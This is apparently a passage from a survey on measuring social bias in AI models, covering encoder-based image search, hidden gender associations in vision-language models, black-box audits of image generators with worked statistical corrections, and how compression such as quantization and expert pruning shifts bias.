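An image search system based on an encoder such as CLIP ranks pictures or text by similarity, so any bias in the encoder can directly affect the results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured how closely the two are related. They first calculated how much closer each portrait was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones:

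d = (mean similarity to positive words − mean similarity to negative words) / standard deviation of all these similarities

They then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the portrait from a set of about 20,000 and averaged how positive the sentences' key words were. Across 114 analyses, which included searches from text to images and tests without social groups, the two kinds of measure had an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order. Portraits of Black women had the most negative associations and portraits of Asian women the most positive.

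A high correlation is expected because both numbers come from the same similarity scores. It confirms that a simple search does little to correct the encoder's bias, but it does not measure how large that bias is.

Ghate and colleagues also conclude that larger and better models pass on more bias. For portraits of white women, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. But the larger model also had higher correlations in tests that involved no social groups, so it may just follow all of its associations more consistently. The study covers only two sizes of CLIP and one other model, BLIP-2, too few to establish a general trend.

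The direction of the bias can depend on the encoder. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used four CLIP and OpenCLIP models to search FairFace for 33 healthcare jobs. Men made up 10% or less of the top 100 results for "nurse" in every model, but between 13% and 81% for "dermatologist", depending on the model.

### Associations that models don't express

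An output test can miss an association that a model has learned but doesn't put into words. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, looked for such associations in four open models. They used 60 synthetic pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people at work whose sex was not visible, such as faceless figures. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe a picture, but all four usually answered "male" when asked to guess.

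| Occupation | Women in US workforce | "Male" guesses, Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

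To find out what the models had encoded, the researchers compared each image token with lists of male and female words. A token's score is the average over its 20 nearest words, counting each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, so 15 female and 5 male words give 0.5. A picture's score is the average score of the 5% of its tokens that lean most strongly either way.

For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the image tokens leaned female in the middle layers, but that leaning faded or reversed in the last layers, while male leanings lasted to the end. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same pattern, so post-training probably didn't create it.

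The association in the middle layers affects the model's answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed the direction that separates female from male words from Qwen2-VL's image tokens in one middle layer. The model then guessed that the nurse was female in 6 of 20 pictures (30%), down from 13 (65%). Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised female guesses for three other occupations from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

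However, the fading in the last layers may not cause the male guesses. A model produces its answer from the last text token, which can collect information from the image tokens in earlier layers, so what the image tokens encode by the end of the network may no longer matter. Adding the female direction in the late layers didn't change the guesses, which fits this explanation, although the addition was small relative to the activity in those layers.

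Measurements like these can help detect bias in systems that use a model's internal numbers rather than its answers. In a preliminary test, the internal numbers for pictures of florists and preschool teachers were closest to those for reference pictures of women 70% to 80% of the time, although the models mostly guessed "male". A search tool built on these numbers could therefore have the opposite bias from a chatbot built on the same model. The reference pictures showed women indoors and men outdoors, so similar scenes may explain part of the result.

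Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, use a different method to find the layers where a change in activity has the greatest effect on the answer. They ask whether a photograph contains, for example, a female nurse, and then repeat the question with the opposite gender. During the second run, they replace part of one layer's activity with its activity from the first. If Y is the model's preference for "yes" over "no",

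total effect = Y(opposite question) − Y(original question)

indirect effect = Y(opposite question) − Y(opposite question, one layer partly replaced)

If changing the question lowers Y by 1.0 and the replacement at one layer restores 0.6, that layer accounts for 60% of the total effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first language layer accounted for 33% and the last for 65%.

The method doesn't isolate bias. If the photograph shows a woman, even a fair model should respond differently to "female nurse" and "male nurse". The last layers are closest to the answer, so replacing their activity would have a large effect in almost any model. The result for LLaVA's vision encoder, about 35%, is also puzzling because the encoder processes only the picture. Its activity should be the same for both questions, so replacing it should change nothing.

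To test whether the method identifies good places to intervene, Zhao and colleagues weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time. The layers' indirect effects had a correlation of only 0.33 with the changes in the bias score, and weakening the layer with the second-largest effect barely changed the score. Weakening the vision layers changed it a great deal, but perhaps only because the model could no longer process the picture properly. As with the experts in FARE, a component's sensitivity to gender is a poor guide to whether editing it will reduce bias. The method can suggest which layers to examine, but auditors still need to test the model's outputs to find out whether an edit reduces bias or just damages the model.

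## How is a generative model audited from the outside?

A black-box audit uses only the requests and the model's responses, which any customer can see. It can establish that a model treats groups differently, and by how much, without access to its weights, training data or routing logs. Every step involves choices that can change the audit's conclusion, and the auditor makes several of them before the model produces any output.

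### From a suspected harm to a set of prompts

The auditor first states whom the model might harm, how, and in what use. Suppose a publisher wants AI-generated pictures for a school textbook and worries that pupils will conclude that chemists are men. The auditor would request "a chemist" many times and count the women. If the publisher instead worried that the tool ignores instructions, the auditor would request "a female chemist" many times and count the pictures of men.

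An auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. American audits often use census categories, which leave out divisions that matter elsewhere. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, tested chatbots by having them complete sentences such as "the most intelligent engineer in the office is". Every model chose from a narrow range of surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, and none chose a surname associated with Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. An audit that sorted people into white, Black, Asian and Hispanic would have put all of these engineers in one category and missed the pattern. Gemini and Grok both named a person cleaning sewage "Rajesh Kumar", a generic name. The test therefore showed that Dalits were missing from prestigious jobs, but it did not show that these two models link them to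 low-status ones.

An auditor can write prompts that leave the person's group unspecified, or use counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the feature under test. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) requested portraits of people in 210 occupations, once from a "high income family" and once from a "low income family". Each pair names the same occupation, so a consistent difference in skin colour must come from the wording about income.

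A pair of test sentences can't isolate one kind of bias if the sentences differ in several ways. If one has an old man forgetting his keys and the other a young woman losing her wallet, a model's preference could reflect age, sex or the object. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) cites earlier criticism that StereoSet, WinoBias and WinoGender are ambiguous about what counts as a stereotype. Even a precise score on such a test may measure something other than stereotyping.

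The style a prompt specifies also affects what an audit can detect. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style photographs with a neutral expression and a clean background, which makes faces easier to classify but removes the clothing, activities and settings in which a stereotype might appear.

The auditor then sends each prompt many times, in separate sessions, because a model that can see its earlier answers may balance them. Cao and colleagues instead had language models "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" per request. Asking for a batch and using the word "diverse" both encourage variety, so the results apply to models told to vary their output. The researchers also removed duplicate profiles, which can hide a model's tendency to repeat itself. The auditor also records refusals, since they may affect some groups or topics more than others.

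### A worked example with 400 pictures

Suppose the publisher's auditor generates 400 pictures of "a chemist", and 120 of them, or 30%, show women. The auditor doesn't know the true count and estimates it with a classifier that correctly labels 95% of women and 90% of men. The classifier labels 114 of the 120 women correctly and mistakes 28 of the 280 men for women, so it counts 142 women, or 35.5%.

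An auditor who knows these error rates can undo the distortion. The classifier labels 10% of men as women, so

corrected share = (reported share − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30

Without the correction, this classifier would make most skewed generators look more balanced than they are. A generator that drew no women would appear to draw 10% women, and one that drew only women would appear to draw 95%.

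The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by 0.85. The 95% sampling interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.355 × 0.645 / 400) / 0.85 = 0.30 ± 0.055

or 24.5% to 35.5%. With perfect labels, the margin would be 4.5 points instead of 5.5.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates are exact. If the auditor estimated them from 200 photographs of women and 200 of men, they are uncertain too, and the interval widens to between 23.4% and 36.6%. The table compares each version with parity and with the US workforce, in which 36% of chemists are women, according to government figures used in *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

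| Calculation | Women, with 95% interval | Compared with parity (50%) | Compared with US chemists (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.5% (30.8–40.2) | 14.5 points too low | No detectable difference |
| Corrected, error rates exact | 30.0% (24.5–35.5) | 20 points too low | 6 points too low, barely significant |
| Corrected, error rates estimated | 30.0% (23.4–36.6) | 20 points too low | 6 points too low, but could be chance |

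The finding that the model's output departs from parity holds in every row, but whether it also departs from the labour statistic depends on the correction and on how well the auditor knows the classifier's error rates. Error rates measured on photographs may not hold for generated pictures. If the classifier recognised only 85% of generated men, the corrected share would be 25.6%.

All of these intervals apply to one prompt. If the 400 pictures came from 40 different wordings, with ten pictures each, pictures from the same wording would tend to resemble each other and so provide less information. If the correlation between pictures from the same wording were 0.3, the margin would grow from 5.5 to 10.6 points. Adding wordings is usually better than adding pictures per wording, given how much Balestri's results changed between "a person" and "someone".

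Published intervals often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Mucher and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each generator's racial mix and the census, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.310 for Flux Schnell, 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with intervals only about 0.01 wide. Those intervals seem to treat the 150 prompts as fixed. The variation between prompts implies a margin of about 0.03 on either side, which still separates Stable Diffusion from the other two. A generator that sampled people in exact census proportions would still score around 0.06, because 100 pictures rarely match a population exactly.

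A useful report gives the exact prompts, the model version and date, the settings, the number of refusals, the labelling method with its error rates, and the reference. Without these details, nobody can repeat the audit. Even with them, repeating it may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model version, as has happened with some of those that van der Linden and colleagues tested.

### Uniform shift and exaggeration

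An audit of many occupations needs more than an average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for Runway Gen-4. The invented figures below show the share of women that two generators depict in three jobs.

| Job | Workforce | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Editor | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Librarian | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 50% |

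Generator A underrepresents women by ten percentage points in every job. Generator B exaggerates the existing differences between jobs, but its average share of women is correct. Adding women to every prompt would help A but make B overrepresent women among librarians even more.

Van der Linden and colleagues separated the two effects in a study of text rather than pictures. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, one per request. They put the total at over 1.5 million, although the sample sizes they list add up to about 1.27 million. For each group, they fitted a curve:

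log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β(b − b₀)

Here p is the group's share in the profiles, b is its share in the workforce, and b₀ is its workforce share in the median occupation, about 36% for women. When b = b₀, α alone determines p, and the shift is the distance between p and b₀. The steepness β measures exaggeration.

For all four models together, α was −0.85 and β was 13.26. With these values, the curve gives 30% women in the median occupation, 6 points below their share of the workforce. It gives 5% women where they make up 20% of the workforce, and 91% where they make up 60%. The researchers summarise the slope as only 0.17 above parity, which makes this exaggeration sound much milder than it is.

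The pooled shift of −6.1 points is misleading. Measured separately, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral had shifts of +10.7, +9.1 and +6.9 points, and only Gemini had a negative one, at −7.6. The four shifts average +4.8. Adjusting all four models to correct the pooled shift would push three of them further from the labour data.

Gemini's overall figure also combines shifts in opposite directions. Women make up 15% of engineers and 20% of software developers in the labour data, but 78% and 85% in Gemini's profiles. The overall shift can still be negative because the researchers used robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the curve. Across the four models, the majority sex differed from the workforce's in 27 of 164 model-occupation pairs, and in 20 of these the model turned a male majority into a female one. All four models did this for chefs. A single curve can't show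 these reversals, so an audit should also publish the results for each occupation.

Van der Linden and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers varied. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same sex. When a model always returns the same answer to a prompt, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 profiles adds almost no information, and testing new wordings would be more useful. The study used only one wording, so its results may not hold for others.

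Cao and colleagues avoid an external reference by measuring how strongly two attributes go together. They use Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

where χ² measures the departure from independence, n is the number of profiles, and k and r are the numbers of categories. If a model writes 50 men and 50 women, and makes 40 of the men and 10 of the women engineers and everyone else a nurse, V is 0.6. It would be 0 if men and women had the same mix of jobs. V therefore detects stereotyped differences between groups but not a uniform shortage of one group.

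Testing one attribute at a time can also miss a bias against a combination of attributes. Suppose a model makes every white man and Black woman a manager, and every white woman and Black man a guard, with equal numbers in each group. Half of each sex and half of each race are managers, so V is 0 for sex and for race, but it is 1 for the four combined groups. In tests of 12 language models, Cao and colleagues found attributes that looked fair separately but showed high bias in combination.

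### Association tests

Counting requires a recognisable person in each picture, but association tests compare whole pictures, so they can also detect differences in objects, settings and style. They are based on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "women" and "family".

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, generate pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a child studying astronomy", and from versions that specify a boy or a girl. CLIP measures how similar the pictures are. A neutral picture's association is

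average similarity to the boys' pictures − average similarity to the girls' pictures

The researchers repeat this for a contrasting concept, such as art, and subtract. If the average association is 0.06 for science and 0.02 for art, the score is 0.04. They then shuffle the pictures between the two concepts 1,000 times to see how often chance produces a larger difference. The effect size d is the score divided by the spread of the individual associations. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. A positive score means the first concept is closer to "pleasant" or "male".

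| Comparison | Score | p-value | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant | 0.033 | below 0.001 | 1.49 |
| Musical instruments / weapons, pleasant | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.53 |
| European / African American, pleasant | 0.011 | 0.270 | 0.32 |
| Light / dark skin, pleasant | −0.025 | 0.019 | −1.24 |
| Straight / gay, pleasant | 0.033 | 0.003 | 1.11 |
| Judaism / Christianity, pleasant | −0.003 | 0.442 | −0.10 |
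| Science / arts, male | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Careers / family, male | 0.026 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |

After a correction for eight tests, three results remain significant. One is the comparison of flowers and insects, which checks that the method works. The other two, on sexual orientation and on careers and family, are the only significant evidence of social bias. The score for skin colour favours dark skin, the reverse of the usual stereotype, but isn't significant after the correction.

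The test subtracts the result for one concept from the result for another, so a model that drew boys for both science and art could score zero. It detects an exaggerated difference between the concepts but misses a shift that affects both equally, so auditors also need to count the boys and girls in the images.

*Measuring Bias in Multimodal Models* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) combines four associations into the Multimodal Composite Association Score (MCAS). Two measure how close the generated pictures are to pictures of men and women, and to words such as "he" and "she". The other two do the same for the prompt. A positive total means a male association. The total for "CEO" was 0.080 for DALL-E 2 and 0.074 for Stable Diffusion, and the totals for "nurse" were −0.112 and −0.133.

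These numbers have no natural scale, so a reader can't tell from them how many of the chief executives were men. The researchers also label a score of −0.005 for a lathe "female" and one of 0.003 "male", without testing whether either differs from zero. One component compares only the prompt with gender words, so a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women could still get a biased total from CLIP's text associations. *Generated Bias* (2024) explains that MCAS measures bias within the embeddings, not against an external benchmark. An auditor should report the four components separately and rely on those that involve the generated pictures.

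### Biases that nobody listed in advance

All of these methods test for a bias that the auditor already suspects. Open-ended methods instead have a language model suggest what to check. In OpenBias, which D'Incà and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model reads captions and proposes biases, along with questions to detect them. The generator then makes images from the captions, and a vision-language model answers the questions about each image. OpenBias uses entropy to measure how evenly the answers are spread, so its built-in standard for no bias is an even spread.

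Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, add counterfactual prompts. For "a computer programmer", GPT-3 might suggest gender as a possible bias and write versions with a male and a female programmer. The generator makes 48 pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model lists what they contain. The similarity of two sets of pictures is

CAS = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

where w and w′ are the frequencies of the same item, such as "glasses" or "beard", in the two sets. If the neutral pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to the male set and 0.3 to the female set, both values differ from their mean by 0.25. The largest possible difference is 0.5, so the bias score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

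Equal similarities can mean that the neutral pictures are diverse, as Chinchure and colleagues interpret them, or that the pictures are equally unlike every version. If the language model proposed only Black and Asian programmers as alternatives, a generator that always drew white programmers could get a bias score near zero. An auditor therefore has to check that the list of alternatives is complete.

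Discovery tools are hard to compare because each developer decides what the tools should find. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 91.6% accuracy for its own detector and 31.1% for OpenBias, but its benchmark includes traits that OpenBias was not designed to detect, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, and human annotators had removed ambiguous pictures. *MineTheGap* (2025) lists captions whose biases OpenBias missed. For one caption, about a hedgehog in a rattan basket, OpenBias considered the type of animal and the basket's material but rejected both because the caption specifies them. Rejecting them seems correct, and missing a bias about hedgehogs is not evidence that a tool would miss one about people.

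Users can find problems that tests written by researchers or language models miss. In 2024, users publicised pictures from Google's Gemini that showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers. An audit that looked only for missing minorities would have scored those pictures as a success. In the caste test, too, people who knew a society asked questions that standard categories leave out. However, users tend to share the worst results and rarely record how often they tried, so their reports can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. To estimate that, an auditor can turn a report into a fixed set of prompts and run each one several hundred times.

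### How reliable are the labels?

In Mucher and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a race to each picture. Two of the researchers checked its labels by labelling a random 300 of the pictures themselves. They agreed with each other at a score of 0.786 and with Gemini at an average of 0.715, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the category "Hispanic", agreement among all three was only 0.463. Gemini often chose this label for pictures that the researchers considered white, so the audit may overstate the Hispanic share and understate the white share.

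A generated person has no identity, so labels can only describe how others perceive the picture, whereas census and labour statistics record how people identify themselves. This mismatch is worst for "Hispanic", which refers to origin and has no single appearance.

The model's racial categories may also differ from those in the labour data. US labour statistics count Hispanic workers twice, once as Hispanic and once under white, Black or another race. Suppose that 55 of 100 cooks are white and not Hispanic, and another 25 are both white and Hispanic. The official white share is 80%. A model that copied this workforce exactly but gave each person one label would show 55% white cooks, and would appear to underrepresent them by 25 points. In van der Linden and colleagues' study, the white share was on average 31 points lower than in the labour data, and fewer than 1% of profiles had more than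 one racial label. Double counting probably explains a large part of that gap. It may also explain why the researchers infer from the labour data that a third of cooks are multiracial.

Classifying people in generated pictures by skin colour avoids racial categories, but skin colour is hard to measure. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight, and it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The Monk scale has ten shades and covers dark skin more fully. Mucher and colleagues measured the lightness of skin pixels from 0 to 100. Pictures labelled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion and 50.1 in Imagen, but shadows and lighting affect these values. Skin colour also influences which pictures are labelled Black.

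Maurya and colleagues tested how well models and people use the Monk scale. They showed three vision-language models about 1,500 photographs that experts had already labelled for reference, and 60 volunteers in Munich labelled 108 pictures each. The table also gives the shares of answers in the correct broad group (light, fair or dark) and of exact matches, calculated from the published counts.

| Labeller | Average error, in shades | Correct broad group | Agreement beyond chance | Exact matches |
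|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% | 0.71 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% | 0.69 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% | 0.57 | 19% |
| Volunteers, average | 1.46 | 59% | 0.34 | 26% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the reference labels. The best volunteer matched the exact shade slightly more often, at 37%, although Maurya and colleagues write that GPT-5 mini beat that volunteer on every measure. GPT-4o mini failed to give a usable answer about a quarter of the time, and its scores exclude those cases. The photographs show only 19 people, so the results may not generalise to other faces, and the volunteers were not trained annotators.

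The researchers then had GPT-5 mini label the 2,515 usable portraits from their income experiment. It labeled people from "low income" families as darker by 1.61 shades in GPT-5 Image Mini, 1.54 in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.79 in Grok 2 Image. Random errors of about one shade per picture would mostly average out over this many portraits, but not if the generators gave poorer people dimmer lighting and GPT-5 mini mistook this for darker skin. Asking for a plain background and a neutral expression left gaps of 1.52, 1.43 and 0.64 shades, so background and expression explain little of the effect. These prompts didn't keep the lighting constant, however, and the researchers never tested GPT-5 mini's accuracy on generated faces.

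Model judges that rate quality or offensiveness need further checks, because they can be biased themselves. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness* describes four open models that were far more likely to call the same statement very offensive when the text attributed it to a Black person. The gap was smaller when a picture conveyed the speaker's race. With a judge like this, an audit could find a difference between groups even when the outputs are identical. Auditors can test for this bias by swapping the group in a sample of outputs and having the judge rate them again. They can also check whether rephrasing the question given to the judge changes its ratings, since vision-language models' answers can change with the wording.

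Having a second model review the first one's reasoning can make answers more or less accurate. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied misleading cues, such as a false expert endorsement, rather than social bias. With such an endorsement in the question, Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% of factual questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when GPT-4o reviewed its reasoning but fell to 50.0% when Kimi-K2.5 did, even though Kimi-K2.5 scored 82.0% by itself. A model's own resistance to a bias is therefore a poor guide to whether it will correct another model, so auditors need to test the combination they plan to use.

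### Tying a score to a harm

Much of the research on image generators starts from what is easy to measure rather than from a harm. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated images. By its classification, 28 of them start by predicting the sex of the person shown. These methods can detect that women are missing from the images, but if women appeared as often as men, most would not detect that they were shown in demeaning poses. They also usually force everyone into two categories.

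Luna and colleagues propose the THUMB card, a short form that an auditor completes for a particular use of a model. The auditor records the context, how bias might appear, an example, the suspected harms and the tests chosen to look for them. The five types of harm are skewed representation, stereotyping, loss of dignity, poorer service, and effects on decisions or opportunities. The three sample cards cover police sketches, public health and media images, and educational or creative pictures.

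For the textbook publisher, a card would link the worry about pupils to prompts for "a chemist" and a count of women in the resulting pictures. It would also record why the auditor compared that count with parity rather than with the labour statistic. A second line could cover requests for "a female chemist", where the suspected harm is poorer service and the right measure is the share of pictures that follow the instruction.

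The cards make it harder to report a number without saying why it matters, and they let a reader see which harms the auditor never tested. They don't specify how many pictures to make, how accurate the labels must be or what result counts as a failure. They also don't make a weak measure valid. The card for police sketches, for example, recommends association tests, whose scores have no established link to what investigators would do with a picture.

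The level of scrutiny also depends on a judgement about risk, which the cards base on the tiers of the EU's AI Act. Educational pictures fall into the lowest tier and receive a light audit. But Mucher and colleagues open their argument for stricter testing with a child who asks a school's AI tool for pictures of a lawyer and sees one white man after another. An auditor who accepted the tier without question might do the least testing on pictures shown to the youngest audiences.

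Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards in a complete audit. One test would be to have several teams audit the same generator for the same use, half with the cards and half without. If the cards work, the teams that use them should choose more similar tests, miss fewer harms and agree more often on the verdict.

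## Do audit results still hold after a model is compressed?

Audit results do not reliably hold after a model is compressed. Shrinking a model can change who gets biased answers even when its average scores barely change. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every language model with a broad audience runs in compressed form, yet developers test the full version and rarely retest it after compression.

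Developers commonly compress models in three ways. Quantization rounds each weight so it can be stored in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. To decide what to round or delete, developers often run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model and measure which parts matter.

### Dropping and merging experts

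Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 61 GB of memory, although it uses only about a tenth of its parameters per token. Developers can save memory by deleting whole experts. The simplest methods delete those that the router rarely selects on the calibration data. A newer method, REAP, scores each expert by its contribution when selected:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖, over the calibration tokens x that reach expert j

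Here gⱼ is the router's weight and ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the size of the expert's output. Suppose an expert's outputs have a size of 10, and the router gives it a weight of 0.4 on Lithuanian tokens but 0.05 on the few English tokens it receives. The expert scores 4 with Lithuanian calibration data and 0.5 with English. If the cut-off is 1, calibrating on English removes it.

*English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found this effect in real models. Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash held up well when pruned with Lithuanian calibration data, but degraded more than the other tested models with English data. Removing half of the experts lowered reading comprehension by 11.5 to 66.4 points, depending on the model, when averaged over all calibration sets. Writing in Lithuanian deteriorated most. After English calibration, models that had lost a quarter of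 their experts mostly invented Lithuanian-looking words, and those that had lost half mostly switched to English. This fits the evidence that some languages depend on few experts in the last layers, though the deleted experts may handle word fragments or non-English text in general.

Other results are milder. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), English calibration data worked about as well as data matched to each of seven languages, except under heavy pruning. Those tests covered reasoning and knowledge, which may be less fragile than writing. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) found that the experts needed to translate into one language also served others. Expert pruning can therefore harm performance in a language, depending on the model, the task and the calibration data.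 Nobody appears to have shown that the deleted experts serve particular demographic groups.

Developers can also merge experts by averaging their weights. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared the pruning method REAP with the merging method REAM on tasks from a web-hosting company. With a quarter of the experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 93.6% of its quality on two writing tasks after pruning but only 62.5% after merging, probably because pruning leaves the surviving experts intact, while merging replaces many of them with averages.

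In one of these tasks, describing a web domain, the share of acceptable answers in languages other than English fell from 92.6% to 76.6% after pruning and to 55.1% after merging. The share hardly changed in English. Most of the merged model's extra failures came from copying the prompt's English phrase "This domain is", which isn't an error in an English answer. Across the other four tasks, only one of 32 comparisons showed significantly more damage outside English.

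In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, Szentmiklossy (2026) tested social bias directly in the same Qwen3 model and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Merging experts with similar outputs caused the most instability, and the results of expert compression depended heavily on the proportion of safety data. Quantization caused less instability but still had an effect. Some heavily pruned versions looked less erratic on fairness benchmarks, although their answers had drifted further from the original model's. The study appeared as a conference poster and its abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unknown.

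### Quantization and unanswerable questions

Most of the published numbers come from dense models. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applied several quantization methods to four models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The BBQ score covers ambiguous questions, with 0 as neutral and 100 as the maximum. RedditBias measures stereotype preference, and a score of 50 means parity.

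| Version | General knowledge (MMLU) | BBQ bias score | RedditBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 73.4 |
| 8-bit (AWQ) | 62.0 | 5.7 | 73.3 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 64.8 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| 3-bit (AWQ) | 42.6 | 13.0 | 66.7 |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations (SmoothQuant) | 47.5 | 2.3 | 65.7 |

At 4 bits with AWQ, the BBQ score nearly doubled while general knowledge improved slightly, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in BBQ. The effect depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B had a BBQ score of 2.2 both before quantization and at 3 bits.

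Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked at how quantization changed models' answers to individual questions. They gave three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each, at five levels of precision. They then took the questions on which the unquantized model never chose the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew it at least once after quantization.

| Model | Newly biased, 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
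|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Perplexity is a poor predictor of new bias here. Mistral's perplexity rose the least, yet its rate of newly biased questions was almost three times Qwen's. The published averages imply that the 3-bit models chose the stereotype about 90% of the time on the questions that changed. Chance could produce a single stereotyped answer in five tries, but it doesn't explain a rate this high.

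Rath and Maliakkal's averages suggest that quantized models guess more often, with the increase split about equally between stereotyped answers and answers that name the other person. Between full precision and 3 bits, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which name the other person, must therefore have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. BBQ's standard bias score equals the stereotyped share minus the other-person share, so it would have stayed at about 0.11. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantized models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining, but the averages don't show that the stereotypes became stronger. The extra guessing is still harmful if it means accusing someone without evidence.

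Compression often changes individual responses from biased to unbiased or the reverse. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports that, in tests of 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses switched in this way while overall scores stayed the same. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. A newer version of the study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), adds that on some datasets only 40% to 55% of the changes flagged by its automated judge were real, so the rates for those datasets are upper limits.

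### Averages that hide a group's losses

Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), 3-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B raised stereotype preference by about 6 points on sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 points on sentences about women, so the overall score barely moved. The largest shifts for single categories are less informative. Stereotype preference for "secretary" fell by 53 points after one kind of pruning, but the 95% interval runs from 14 to 78 points, and the largest of many small-sample results will usually look dramatic.

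Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, found a similar problem in speech recognition. They removed layers from the top of a Whisper speech encoder attached to a language model, and each time retrained the small network that connects the two. The table gives word errors per 100 words.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Gap | Ratio |
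|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Removing two layers lowered the average error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, who already had the most errors. That increase has a p-value of 0.009, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing seven ethnic groups, and the researchers trained each version only once. The gap widens much more clearly when more layers are removed. Errors roughly doubled for both Black and Asian speakers, so the ratio between their error rates hardly changed. The absolute gap matters more to someone who depends on the transcript, because Black speakers ended up with 24 extra errors per 100 words and Asian speakers with 13.

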